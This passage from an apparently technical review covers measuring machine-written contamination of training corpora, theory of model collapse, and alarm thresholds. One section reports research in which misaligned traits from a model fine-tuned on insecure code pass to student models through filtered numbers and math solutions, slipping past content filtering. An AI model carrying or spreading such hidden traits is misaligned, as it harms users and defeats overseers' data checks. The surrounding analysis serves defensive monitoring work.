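2. A frequency can't be negative, so α can be at most *p*(*w*)/*g*(*w*) for every word that machines use. The smallest of these ratios is therefore an upper bound on α.
3. Any value of α from zero up to that bound also works, as long as it is below 1. The human frequencies from the first step are then all non-negative and add up to 1, and mixing them with the machine text reproduces the corpus exactly.

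Collecting more text doesn't help, because all these values of α predict the same corpus. For example, suppose a language has three words. The corpus is 60% "dog", 30% "cat" and 10% "gecko", while machine-written text is half "dog" and half "cat". Dividing each word's share of the corpus by its share of machine-written text gives 1.2 for "dog" and 0.6 for "cat". The smaller ratio sets the limit, so at most 60% of the corpus is machine-written. Each row of the table matches these corpus frequencies exactly.

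| Machine-written share | Human "dog" | Human "cat" | Human "gecko" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 20% | 62.5% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| 60% | 75% | 0% | 25% |

The loss of rare content is just as uncertain as the machine share. If nothing in the corpus is machine-written, people use "gecko" 10% of the time and the corpus represents it correctly. If 60% is machine-written, people use it 25% of the time and it appears in the corpus less than half as often as it should.

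### An assumption that restores an answer

In *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010) studied this problem for any mixture of a known component and an unknown one. They obtain a unique answer by assuming that the unknown component contains none of the known one. For a text corpus, this means that human writing can't be split into a portion distributed exactly like machine text and a remainder. Only the last row of the table satisfies this, because in every other row people sometimes write "cat". The assumption therefore selects the largest possible machine share, 60%.

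The assumption in effect requires a word or phrase that only machines write. A word that only people write, such as "gecko" here, isn't enough. The assumption is doubtful for real text, since people can write almost anything a language model can.

When it fails, the estimate is too high. Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility*, give the relation

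estimate = α + (1 − α)*m*,

where *m* is the smallest ratio of human to machine frequency over all words. In the example, if the true share is 20%, *m* is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 and the estimate is 60%. The error is much smaller if machines have a strongly distinctive habit. With a phrase that is 20 times as common in machine text as in human text, *m* is at most 0.05, and a true share of 10% gives an estimate of at most 14.5%. But a developer without human text can't check how distinctive the phrase is. Small samples cause a further problem, because a machine phrase that happens to be missing from the corpus would push the estimate down to zero.

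Zhu and colleagues also show that partial knowledge of origins can replace the assumption. For any word that machines use,

α = (share of the word's occurrences that are machine-written) × *p*(*w*)/*g*(*w*).

Suppose an investigator traces the origin of a random sample of sentences containing "cat" and finds that a third are machine-written. The overall machine-written share is then 1/3 × 0.6 = 20%. If the investigator can show only that machines wrote at most half of the sentences containing "cat", the overall share is at most 30%. Checking the origin of a few hundred well-chosen sentences could therefore be more useful than collecting millions of unlabelled ones.

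Blanchard and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on the known component, no method can give a useful lower bound on the machine share that is guaranteed to hold for every possible unknown component. This remains true even under their own assumption, because human text could be almost indistinguishable from machine text in any finite sample. A developer who knows only *g* can therefore give an upper bound on contamination with a stated confidence, but can't prove that there is any.

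An archive of human text, without a machine sample, gives a lower bound on α. The human share can be at most the smallest value of *p*(*w*)/*h*(*w*), so α is at least 1 minus that value. If the human frequencies are those in the 20% row, the smallest ratio is 0.1/0.125 = 0.8, for "gecko", so at least 20% of the corpus is machine-written. The bound is exact here because machines never write "gecko". The loss of rare words therefore makes contamination easier to measure, provided that people haven't stopped using those words too.

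Some watermarks have the same identification problem. *Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) shows that a verifier can't determine the watermarked share of a mixed text from green-list counts. Suppose a quarter of the tokens in ordinary text would be green, and a mixed text has 35%. All of it might carry a weak watermark that raises the green share to 35%, or a fifth of it might carry a strong one that raises the share to 75%. The verifier can't distinguish these cases because the watermark's strength depends on the model's next-token probabilities, which the verifier doesn't know.

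Watermarks that give each token a score on a continuous scale can avoid this. In the Gumbel-max method, the scores of unmarked tokens are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while those of marked tokens are rarely close to 0. If scores near 0 occur at 70% of the rate expected in unmarked text, about 30% of the scores carry the watermark. This estimate is less reliable where the model was nearly certain of the next token, which happens more often in collapsed models. Editing one word also disturbs the scores of several tokens after it, so the watermarked share can be lower than the machine-written share.

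### Archives age

The lower bound from an archive counts every difference from the archive as machine-written. People also coin words, stop using others and write about new events, so current human text would differ from a 2021 archive even if language models had never existed.

The mix of pages also changes. English-only pages fell from 39.0% of the total in the first snapshot that Visokay and colleagues studied (January 2019) to 35.9% in the last (August 2026). Content that appears only on such pages would have become 8% rarer even if people had not changed how they write. Over the same period, pages of at least 300 words rose from 49.1% to 54.3%. Detectors perform worst on short text, so they would have caught more machine-written pages even if the true share had stayed the same.

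Visokay and colleagues account for this by estimating prevalence separately for pages of different lengths, languages and types of site. They also let the detectors' error rates shift after 2021, because false positive rates measured on old pages may not apply to new ones. An evaluator can likewise reweight new pages to match the archive's mix, but this can't correct for changes in how people write the same kind of page.

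Collecting new human text of verified origin alongside each new crawl can help separate ordinary change from machine influence. Comparing the new human text with the archive measures how human writing has changed, and comparing it with the crawl measures the effect of machine-written pages. In the earlier "intricate" example, if the frequency in new human text were 0.15% rather than the archived 0.1%, the estimated machine share would fall from 10% to 7.7%.

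Collections of this kind exist, but they are small. Visokay and colleagues used one called AITDNA, which includes 95 English essays and scientific texts that recruited authors wrote without AI assistance. An item would have to occur in about 3% of documents to have a 95% chance of appearing in a sample of 95. About 10,000 verified documents per period would be enough to reveal the loss of half of the earlier watch list of 1,000 rare items. The documents would also need to cover the same genres as the crawl, since essays can't serve as a baseline for shop pages or personal sites.

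Using existing archives takes less work. An evaluator can compare human text from 2019 with human text from 2021 to measure how fast language changed before language models were common, then check whether the change has since accelerated. This is weaker evidence, because language doesn't change at a steady rate. The evaluator can also compare types of site, since machine-written text is far more common on .com pages than on .edu and .gov pages. If a word has become rarer at the same rate on all of them, machine writing is an unlikely cause.

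None of these designs fully isolates the influence of machines, because people may adopt the phrasing of the machine-written text they read. In a parallel collection, that influence appears as ordinary human change. This is correct for estimating contamination, but it hides part of any loss of variety in future training data.

### When the monitor shares the model's bias

A developer without human text may use another model as the reference. This fails if the two models have the same gaps. Suppose 5% of human text concerns rare subjects, but only 2.5% of a generator's output does. If a scoring model trained on the same crawl also assigns them 2.5%, the measured drift is zero. If the scoring model is retrained along with the generator, the share could fall towards zero in both models together. Shumailov and colleagues could see their generated text becoming more predictable because they kept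 the first model as the scorer throughout.

Keeping an old scoring model fixed prevents it from learning from later machine-written text. But the old model itself covers rare text incompletely, and it will assign low probability to human writing on new subjects, so it becomes outdated much as an archive does.

Using several models as judges doesn't necessarily help. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, analyse panels in which each language model answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a page is machine-written. The models may make the same mistakes, because they share training data and developers train some of them on others' outputs. If their answers have the same distribution for human pages as for machine-written ones, any machine share from 0% to 100% fits the observed votes. Assuming that the models flag machine-written pages at least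 as often as human ones doesn't rule out this case, because the rates could be equal.

Tests on pages of known origin do narrow the range. If the judges flag a fraction *r* of pages, catch at least a fraction *a* of machine-written ones and correctly pass at least a fraction *b* of human ones, the machine-written share lies between

(*r* + *b* − 1)/*b* and *r*/*a*.

With *r* = 30%, *a* = 70% and *b* = 95%, the share is between 26% and 43%. The panel therefore still depends on a trusted sample, and the range is wide even with fairly good judges. Chen and colleagues also recommend recording which model gave which answer. In an example about toxic comments, using each model's own error rates made the range about half as wide as counting votes did.

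Detectors do share errors in practice. Visokay and colleagues tested two detectors from the same developer, the commercial Pangram 4 and Open Pangram, on labelled English text. Pangram 4 missed 36% of the machine-written texts that Open Pangram missed, but only 4% of those that Open Pangram caught. The researchers excluded Pangram 4 from their main estimate because treating it as independent would have counted the same evidence twice.

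Their other detector, Binoculars, measures predictability and doesn't learn from labelled examples. Its false positives were independent of Open Pangram's. On 1.77 million English pages from before 2022, both flagged the same 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 expected by chance. But their misses were moderately correlated, at 0.27. Combining detectors of different kinds reduces the problem, but text that both classify as human will still go uncounted.

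### What "reference-free" methods still need

Researchers claim that several methods work without clean human data, or without labels showing which data is human. Each method avoids one kind of trusted input but uses others.

| Method | What it avoids | Trusted inputs it still uses |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang: entropy alarm | Continued access to real text | Anchor examples and starting entropy from a healthy first model, plus real text for validation and repairs |
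| Gambetta and colleagues: selection by surprise | Labels of origin | A pool that starts with human documents, human-written prompts and a pretrained first model |
| Myakala and colleagues: contamination score | Access to the generator and labelled synthetic text | Older human text to set the baseline and threshold, plus three scoring models |
| Gu and colleagues: log-determinant | A human reference set | The base model's outputs, fixed prompts and a fixed embedding model |
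| Mitchell: repetition filter | Any model | None to rank documents, but a human-written test to check the results |
| Amin and colleagues: learning from disagreements | Labels of origin | A clean first dataset, the previous model and a known machine share |

Like any comparison with the first model, Zhang's alarm and the log-determinant can't detect what that model had already lost. Myakala and colleagues acknowledge that their score still depends on scoring models, even though it doesn't need the generator. They haven't tested whether it still works with different scoring models.

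Mitchell's filter comes closest to working without a reference set. It can rank documents by repetition, but it provides no threshold for judging a corpus unhealthy. Developers can recognise extreme repetition from their ordinary knowledge of language, but the early loss of rare names and facts is less obvious.

### The value of knowing where data came from

Records of which items are real and which are model-generated can make a mixed dataset much more valuable. *Minimax bounds for watermarked and masked recursive discrete distribution estimation* (Kanabar and Gastpar, 2026) studies a learner that repeatedly estimates a table of frequencies. Each batch of *n* items mixes real data with samples from the previous estimate, and the learner knows the real share *s* but not which items are real.

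Such a learner can subtract the expected machine contribution and divide the remainder by *s*. Dividing by *s* multiplies the variance of the random error by 1/*s*², so in most cases the batch is about as informative as *ns*² clean items. With perfect labels, the learner can keep only the real items, and the batch is as informative as *ns* clean items. The table applies their formulas to a million items, with a detector that mislabels 5% of real items and 5% of machine-made items.

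| Real share | No labels | Detector with 5% errors | Perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
| 1% | 100 | 1,500 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 18 | 1,000 |

Compared with perfect labels, the imperfect detector helps most while real data is still fairly common. However rare real data becomes, this detector can't make a batch worth more than 19 times its unlabelled value, because it labels 95% of real items as real but also 5% of machine-made ones. Kanabar and Gastpar prove that a watermark can keep up with perfect labels only if the rate at which it misses machine-made items falls along with the share of real data. Their model treats information about a file's origin the same way, so the limit also applies to provenance records. The values are accurate only up to a constant factor, and the theory covers frequency tables, not language models.

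Provenance standards are meant to supply such records. C2PA, a widely known industry standard, attaches to a file a signed statement of which tools created and edited it. Copying the content elsewhere can remove the statement, so its absence is weak evidence about origin. Publishers that sign their work may also cover different subjects from small personal sites, so a reference set of only signed pages could lack the unusual content most needed for monitoring. For older text, the date of capture is a simpler form of provenance. A page that Common Crawl archived in 2019 can't contain the output of a model released in 2024.

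Developers may not need to know the exact machine share to act. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) proves, for a mathematical model of the loop, that training stays within a bounded distance of a stable state when the ratio of human to synthetic data exceeds a threshold. The smallest *p*/*g* ratio gives an upper bound on the machine share, and therefore a lower bound on the human-to-synthetic ratio. If that lower bound exceeds the threshold, the guarantee holds whatever the true share is. If it doesn't, the corpus may still be safe, but the developer would have to trace the origin of a sample of its pages to find out.

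## When measured drift predicts harm and when it does not

Researchers disagree about whether feedback loops threaten realistic training. They define collapse differently and make different assumptions about what happens to old data and how far synthetic data differ from real data. A developer who sees drift needs to know which assumptions fit their training setup, because the same amount of drift can be harmless or serious depending on them.

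### Accumulation limits the average error

Gerstgrasser and colleagues, whose small language models kept a level test loss under accumulation, also proved a limit on the damage in a simple case. They used linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of *d* inputs. The first model learns from *T* real examples. It then relabels the same inputs, adding random noise of variance σ² to each label, and the next model trains on the result. Under replacement, the expected squared error of the *n*th model is

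*n* × σ²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1).

Under accumulation, it is

(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²) × σ²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1).

Round *i* supplies only 1/*i* of the examples in the dataset it joins, so its noise adds 1/*i*² to the squared error. The sum of these terms never exceeds π²/6, about 1.64. The table gives the error relative to that of the first model. The middle column is for a dataset that grows just as fast but contains only the newest model's output.

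| Model | Replacement | Growing, all synthetic | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10th | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100th | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

Under accumulation, about two thirds of the eventual increase in error arrives in the first three rounds of retraining. Error should therefore rise early and then level off, and a continued straight-line climb suggests that old data are dropping out of the training set. A developer who began monitoring at the tenth model would see almost no further change. Some loops do not give a gradual signal. When the team trained models to generate molecule shapes under replacement, most of the damage came in the first synthetic round.

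The proof covers average error and assumes that each round adds only random noise, so it doesn't apply to the fixed bias of truncated sampling. The language experiments also provide limited evidence about rare human content. Their original data were children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the rare content in that data was synthetic.

*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) extends the reassuring result to maximum likelihood, the standard method of choosing the parameters that make the training data most probable. If data accumulates and some standard assumptions hold, models can avoid collapse even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero. But collapse can happen arbitrarily fast in artificial cases the paper constructs that break these assumptions.

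### A small synthetic share can set a floor

In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that even 1% synthetic data can cause collapse. They also analyse linear regression. Real labels follow one set of weights, *w*<sub>1</sub>, and synthetic labels follow another, *w*<sub>2</sub>. The gap between *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub> stays the same as the dataset grows.

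If a fraction *p* of the data is synthetic and the data are unlimited, the fitted weights settle at *w*<sub>1</sub> + *p*(*w*<sub>2</sub> − *w*<sub>1</sub>). For independent inputs with a variance of 1, this leaves a squared error of

*p*²‖*w*<sub>2</sub> − *w*<sub>1</sub>‖²,

which no amount of extra data in the same proportions will remove. Suppose the squared gap and the noise variance are both 1. A synthetic share of 10% then leaves an error of 0.01, and a share of 1% leaves 0.0001. The error from clean data alone is roughly *d*/*n* for *n* examples, so the 1% floor would dominate only beyond 10,000 examples per input. "Collapse" here means that more data stop helping, which is much milder than a model producing nonsense.

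By this definition, the accumulating loop of Gerstgrasser and colleagues collapses too. Its 100th model is trained on 100 times as much data as the first but has 1.63 times the error, whereas the same amount of clean data would have cut the error to about a hundredth. The loop therefore looks safe only when the baseline is its own first model rather than a model trained on the same amount of clean data.

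Under the formula, halving the gap between synthetic and real data also helps exactly as much as halving the synthetic share, so the machine-written share of a corpus is a weak predictor of harm on its own. A developer can look for a floor by training small models on increasingly large samples of the corpus and checking whether loss on real text keeps falling as fast as it does with clean data. However, Dohmatob and colleagues found that poor synthetic data can harm larger models more, at least until a model has more parameters than training examples. Trials on small models may therefore underestimate the damage to a large one.

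### One result, two verdicts

Schaeffer and colleagues describe a dispute over a single figure. In 2023, Alemohammad and colleagues trained a generator of face images on a growing mixture of real and synthetic pictures. The Fréchet distance between its images and real ones doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues read the plateau as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

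Distance can also rise for a reason unrelated to the tail. When a loop repeatedly refits a bell curve, the expected distance from the original grows without limit because the mean wanders, while the spread shrinks. A monitor of total distance would raise an alarm, but it would not distinguish the wandering mean from the shrinking spread.

Schaeffer and colleagues weigh the literature by how closely each study matches what they regard as realistic conditions, in which compute, data quality and dataset size all increase and synthetic data accumulate alongside real data. Meta's Llama models, for example, went from 1.4 trillion training tokens to 15 trillion in three versions. They therefore forecast that average loss will not rise catastrophically, but that models will lose some tail content from the real data, by an unknown amount and at an unknown speed. This forecast is a judgement rather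 than a proof, and it isn't independent of the accumulation result, since Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo worked on both papers. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had connected the accumulation results to measures other than average loss, so early collapse remains an open question.

They also calculate that the expected number of rounds before total collapse in a resampling loop is proportional to the size of the dataset times its entropy. With about a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could therefore train trillions of models before that happened. This is a good argument against worrying about late collapse from sampling error, but not against worrying about rare content, which starts to disappear in the first round however large the corpus is.

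### Fresh real data in every round

Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, study a loop that resembles the web more closely. Each round adds new real data and new synthetic data, nobody deletes anything, and the next model trains on the whole collection without knowing which items are real. Let α be the real share of each round's additions. Suppose that a model trained on *n* clean examples would come within a distance proportional to *n*<sup>−*p*</sup> of the true distribution. After *t* rounds of the contaminated loop, the distance is then at most proportional to

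*t*<sup>−min(*p*, α)</sup>,

apart from a logarithmic factor when *p* and α are equal.

The share α appears in the exponent because past models supply a fraction 1 − α of the data. The training mixture's distance from the truth is therefore at most 1 − α times the average distance of those models from the truth. If the models' distance has shrunk as *t*<sup>−α</sup>, its average over all rounds so far is about *t*<sup>−α</sup>/(1 − α). Multiplying by 1 − α gives *t*<sup>−α</sup> again, so the decline can continue at that rate.

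The loop converges for any α above zero, but the guarantee becomes very weak when α is small. With *p* = 0.5, halving the upper limit given by the formula takes four times as many rounds when α = 0.6 and 1,024 times as many when α = 0.1. Real loops may improve faster than this limit. The team reports that experiments with image and language models fit the theory.

Under these assumptions, distance from a fixed clean reference should fall over the generations. If it rises steadily, an assumption has failed. Low-temperature sampling is a likely cause, since the proof requires unaltered samples from each model. The distance can also fall even when a small group is lost. If the real data share a fixed bias, the loop converges to the biased distribution, and the distance to a reference with the same bias would fall steadily.

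*How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* proves that gradually reducing the share of real data always fails in the long run for a bell-curve model that receives some real data in each generation. This seems to conflict with *When Models Don't Collapse*, where the real share can shrink towards zero. The results probably differ because accumulation also keeps all the earlier data.

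Whether synthetic data cause collapse also depends on their source. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that train on one another's outputs. A model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if its source learns only from stable data, but it collapses if an unstable source contaminates its training data. Developers therefore need to know what data the models that generated their corpus were trained on. A detector's estimate of the machine-written share doesn't show this.

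### One real data point

*Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025) proves that a single real data point can prevent collapse in exponential families, a class of simple distributions that includes bell curves and coin tosses. *Physical Review Letters* published a version on 14 May 2026. Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves* described the result as a way to bypass model collapse, although the theorem requires an outside data point in every round of retraining.

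Each round of their loop combines *M* samples from the current model with *m* samples from an outside source *q*. When *M* is large, the model's parameters θ never settle. In the long run, the probability of finding them at any particular value is proportional to

exp(−2*m* *D*(*q*, θ)),

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly the model predicts the outside source. If *m* is zero, the formula no longer gives a valid distribution and the model collapses.

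Take a model of a coin whose true probability of heads is *q*. The formula implies that the model's probability of heads, *h*, has a long-run density proportional to

*h*<sup>2*mq* − 1</sup>(1 − *h*)<sup>2*m*(1 − *q*) − 1</sup>.

For a fair coin and one real toss per round, both exponents are zero, so every value of *h* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The model hasn't collapsed, because it doesn't get stuck on heads or tails, but it is useless as a description of the coin. In general, the variance of *h* is *q*(1 − *q*)/(2*m* + 1), so the model is as accurate as an average of 2*m* + 1 real tosses, however many synthetic tosses it is trained on.

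Rare outcomes do much worse. If heads has a true probability of 1% and the model gets one real toss per round, the probability it assigns to heads is below 0.01% about 85% of the time. With 100 real tosses per round, it almost never falls that low, but it is still below 0.5% about a quarter of the time. A check that the outputs still vary would pass in both cases, so a monitor has to measure accuracy on the rare items.

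The timescale also limits the theorem's practical relevance. Both collapse and the pull of the outside data take on the order of *M* rounds, so with a million samples per round, neither would be visible within a dozen rounds. Jangjoo and colleagues add that the regime they analysed is very different from that of large neural networks.

### Narrower outputs from better models

Developers often narrow a model's outputs on purpose. Instruction tuning, for example, trains a model on requests paired with suitable answers. Given a question about the capital of France, an untuned model might continue with more quiz questions or a forum argument, while a tuned model will almost always answer. Tuning lowers entropy and moves the outputs away from ordinary web text, so comparing a tuned model with its untuned predecessor could set off most of the alarms described in earlier sections.

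Filtering has a similar effect. Suppose a model attempts 90% of its mathematics problems by a common method, which works 80% of the time, and 10% by a rare method, which works 40% of the time. Keeping only the correct solutions raises accuracy in the training set from 76% to 100%, but it cuts the rare method's share from 10% to 5.3%. Whether this is harmful depends on whether some problems can be solved only by the rare method, and we can't determine that by measuring diversity.

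The case for filtering is weaker when a model's own confidence is used to select its outputs. *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* proves that keeping high-confidence outputs can prevent collapse without any real data. But these outputs tend to be common ones, and Gambetta and colleagues found that training on low-perplexity documents made predictions more concentrated. Average error could stay within a limit while rare content disappears.

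Training on unfiltered output can still improve a model. Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, had small language models generate about five million tokens each without any prompt, then trained each model gently on its own text. Qwen2.5-0.5B improved on science and everyday reasoning tests and kept most of the gain through 40 passes over the data. On school mathematics, text sampled at a temperature of 1.25 produced a sharp early gain that later faded. Training on the same amount of text from a public human-written collection did not reproduce the gains in mathematics or code. LLaMA-3.2-1B, trained the same way on its own text, did not improve at mathematics and got worse at writing code.

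Their comparison of sources shows that perplexity can be a poor way to judge a training set, because the same drift in the data can help one model and harm another. Qwen2.5-0.5B had nearly the same average loss on its own text (9.10 per token) as on LLaMA's (9.01). The corresponding perplexities are about 9,000 and 8,200, high enough that a quality filter would probably reject both texts as gibberish. Yet training on its own text improved the model's reasoning, while training on LLaMA's left it the same or worse. Text from the larger Qwen2.5-7B helped more than text from the stronger but differently trained Qwen3-8B.

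In a separate experiment with Pythia models, self-training cut verbatim recall of memorised passages by over 95% while benchmark scores held steady or improved. This is a benefit for a developer concerned about privacy or copyright, but a monitor that used exact quotations as its rare items would report a severe loss. The experiments ran for only one round of generation, so they don't show whether the gains would last if models were trained repeatedly on generated data.

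The kind of synthetic text matters at larger scales too. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) studied a single round of large-scale training and found that most of the benefit came from rephrased human text. Newly generated textbook-style text often made models worse, even when mixed with a large proportion of natural text, and the pattern resembled model collapse. Rephrasing keeps much of the original's content, which may explain the difference.

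Zhang's false entropy alarm in the run with 10% real text is another case in which output narrowed without a drop in average performance. When drift has a known purpose, a developer can test for the intended gain and separately check whether the change removed rare content.

### Fluent text with failing facts

Harm can also outrun the usual signs of drift. Keisha and colleagues trained the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 1B on mixtures of Wikipedia text and its own continuations, with synthetic shares of 25%, 50% and 100%. They then tested it on 100 questions from each of five subjects, including geography, history and world religions. They describe three stages:

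1. The model answers reliably and follows instructions.
2. Its accuracy falls, but it still gives confident answers in the required format.
3. It stops following the format, and accuracy approaches the level of guessing.

The second stage began only in later generations with 25% synthetic text, around the middle of the run with 50%, and early with 100%, where the third stage followed. The second stage is the most dangerous for users because the answers still look right.

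How soon the third stage appeared depended on the question format. On US history with half the data synthetic, accuracy collapsed by generation 6 when the prompt included worked examples, but accuracy on short-answer questions stayed above chance until about generation 8. Someone using an anchor set with only one question format could therefore confuse a loss of knowledge with a loss of the ability to handle that format.

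The team also tried training on text about world religions, the subject of one of the tests. Accuracy on that test fell by 0.054 percentage points per generation, compared with 0.84 points under general training. The comparison doesn't measure accuracy on other subjects, which the narrower corpus might have covered poorly. Even the faster decline is less than one question in 100 per generation, so on a test of this size it would take many generations to distinguish from chance.

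The decline was visible in ordinary metrics. Perplexity reached 170 under general training, compared with 35 under training on religious texts, and entropy fell quickly with fully synthetic data. The study supports the claim that fluency is a poor guide to factual accuracy better than it supports the claim that perplexity gives no warning.

### Losses confined to one group

Proskurina and colleagues measured the gender gap in their biography experiment by comparing how often the model recognised each of 28 occupations in men's and in women's biographies, then averaging the squared differences. In one loop, the model continued the opening words of human biographies, and in another it wrote new biographies after reading three human examples.

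| Round | MMLU, from opening words | Gender gap | MMLU, from examples | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text only | 42.1 | 13.2 | 42.1 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 42.0 | 15.8 | 40.6 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 39.5 | 15.4 | 38.8 | 18.8 |
| 3 | 35.5 | 15.9 | 29.2 | 15.6 |
| 4 | 33.8 | 20.4 | 26.9 | 13.9 |
| 5 | 32.1 | 19.4 | 24.6 | 13.5 |

In the first version, the gap widened in round 1 while the exam score barely moved and overall accuracy at recognising occupations rose slightly. The team concludes that fairness degrades before general performance. The round 1 results clearly show that order, but the size of the change is less impressive because training on the human biographies had already widened the gap from 10.3 to 13.2. The exam score was also falling by round 2, so the gap gave about one generation of warning at most.

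The second version would mislead a monitor that tracked only the gap. The gap rose for two rounds and then returned almost to its starting value, but by then the model's exam score had fallen to the level of guessing and its accuracy at recognising occupations had dropped from 80% to 72%. A gap can close because the model has become worse on the group where it used to do better, so a developer should report accuracy for each group alongside the difference.

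The choice of fairness test also matters. On a test that measures how often a model prefers stereotyped sentences, the first version's score rose from 57.8% to 61.3% in round 1 and ended at 55.6%, with no steady trend.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The hardest harm to see in training data is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's trait from output unrelated to that trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues (*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, 2026) instructed a "teacher" model, GPT-4.1 nano, to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't in a plain numerical format and fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no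 such effect.

Harmful traits passed to students in the same way. The team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which makes it give hostile or dangerous answers on other subjects. They had it write numbers and removed 34 with bad associations, such as 666. Students trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers to neutral questions about 10% of the time, roughly ten times the rate in the comparison groups. Students trained on its worked solutions to school mathematics problems did so about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% in the comparison groups, even after the team had removed wrong answers and any sign of misalignment from the solutions.

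The effect depends on a shared starting point. Students reliably acquired the trait only when they and the teacher began from the same or closely matched weights, and a proof for a single small training step explains why. Write Δ for the change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and *J* for the matrix that describes how a small change in each weight affects the model's outputs on the training inputs. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about *J*Δ. A student that starts from the original weights and takes a small step to match those outputs, with squared error as the loss, moves in the direction *J*<sup>T</sup>*J*Δ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

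Δ<sup>T</sup>*J*<sup>T</sup>*J*Δ = ‖*J*Δ‖²,

which is never negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at worst at right angles to it, whatever the training data are about. With different starting weights, the student has a different *J* and the argument fails.

Feedback loops often meet this condition, because many developers train each generation from the same base model or from its predecessor. Searching the data for the trait is unlikely to help. When Cloud and colleagues put the number sequences in the prompt of a copy of the model instead of training it on them, the copy's preferences didn't change. Developers have to test the trained model's behaviour and keep records of which model wrote each dataset.

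Later work disagrees about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the paper concentrates on open-weight models, and its explanation is hard to check for the GPT models. The proof doesn't depend on LoRA, but it covers only one small training step. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found subliminal learning in eight new tasks, but its strength varied widely. When the task was writing summaries, a preference for whales passed to the student almost every time and a preference for giraffes never did, so a test for one trait is weak evidence about another. The paper also presents a method for identifying and blocking such transfer without reducing performance on the task.

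### Whether a deployed model has collapsed

According to Live Science's 2026 report on the one-data-point result, nobody has documented model collapse in a deployed system. This is fairly good evidence against late collapse, since users would notice if a widely used model started producing repetitive nonsense.

It is much weaker evidence of early collapse. Live Science suggests that blander or less accurate answers could be signs of a minor form of collapse, but instruction tuning can also make answers blander, and models gave false answers long before synthetic text was common. To attribute a decline to a feedback loop, an investigator would need results on the same rare items from several successive models, a record of each model's training data, and a comparison model trained without the synthetic part. Outsiders seldom have the training records or the comparison model. Minchev and colleagues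 are developing collapsebench, a framework for running such comparisons in a standard way, though on loops that researchers set up themselves.

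## Setting alarms and what they can assure

Measurements vary from one generation to the next even when a model is healthy. An alarm is a rule, fixed before the results come in, for deciding how much change is too much. To set one, a developer needs to know how much a healthy model's results vary and how many chances the rule will have to go off by accident.

### Measuring ordinary variation

The most direct way to measure normal variation is to train the same model several times on unchanged data and measure each copy. The runs should differ in everything that will differ between real generations, such as the starting weights, the order of the data and the outputs drawn for the test. Measuring one model twice captures only the variation between samples of its outputs, so it understates how much healthy results vary.

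The repeated runs also need the same training set-up as the loop. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, the standard deviation of the loss was 15 times larger in one set-up than in another.

A handful of runs gives an uncertain threshold. If *m* runs have an average of *a* and a standard deviation of *s*, and results roughly follow a bell curve, a new healthy model will score below

*a* − *t* *s* √(1 + 1/*m*)

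Suppose a developer scores *n* healthy training runs and finds an average of *m* and a standard deviation of *s*. If the scores are normally distributed, an alarm that sounds when a new healthy run scores below *m* − *t* · *s* · √(1 + 1/*n*) will be false 5% of the time, where *t* comes from Student's t-distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in *s*. With five runs, *t* is 2.13 and the threshold is 2.3 standard deviations below the average. A developer who set the threshold at 1.645 standard deviations below the average, the usual figure for large samples, would get false alarms about 10% of the time.

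Most developers cannot afford to train a large model five times. They can instead repeat runs of a smaller model, or start several short runs from one checkpoint of the large model with the data in different orders. Neither is a close substitute, because a smaller model may vary by a different amount, and runs from a shared checkpoint probably vary too little because they have most of their training in common. Whichever runs are used to set the threshold, they should be separate from those used to design the metric, for the same reason that SynthSentry needed a separate pool of documents.

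The threshold also determines how often the alarm misses a real decline. With a well-estimated baseline and a 5% false-alarm rate, a single measurement detects a decline of one standard deviation 26% of the time, two standard deviations 64% of the time, and three standard deviations 91% of the time.

### The cost of checking often

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to each test. Checking ten metrics at 12 checkpoints makes 120 tests, so a healthy model would set off six false alarms on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95<sup>120</sup>, or 99.8%.

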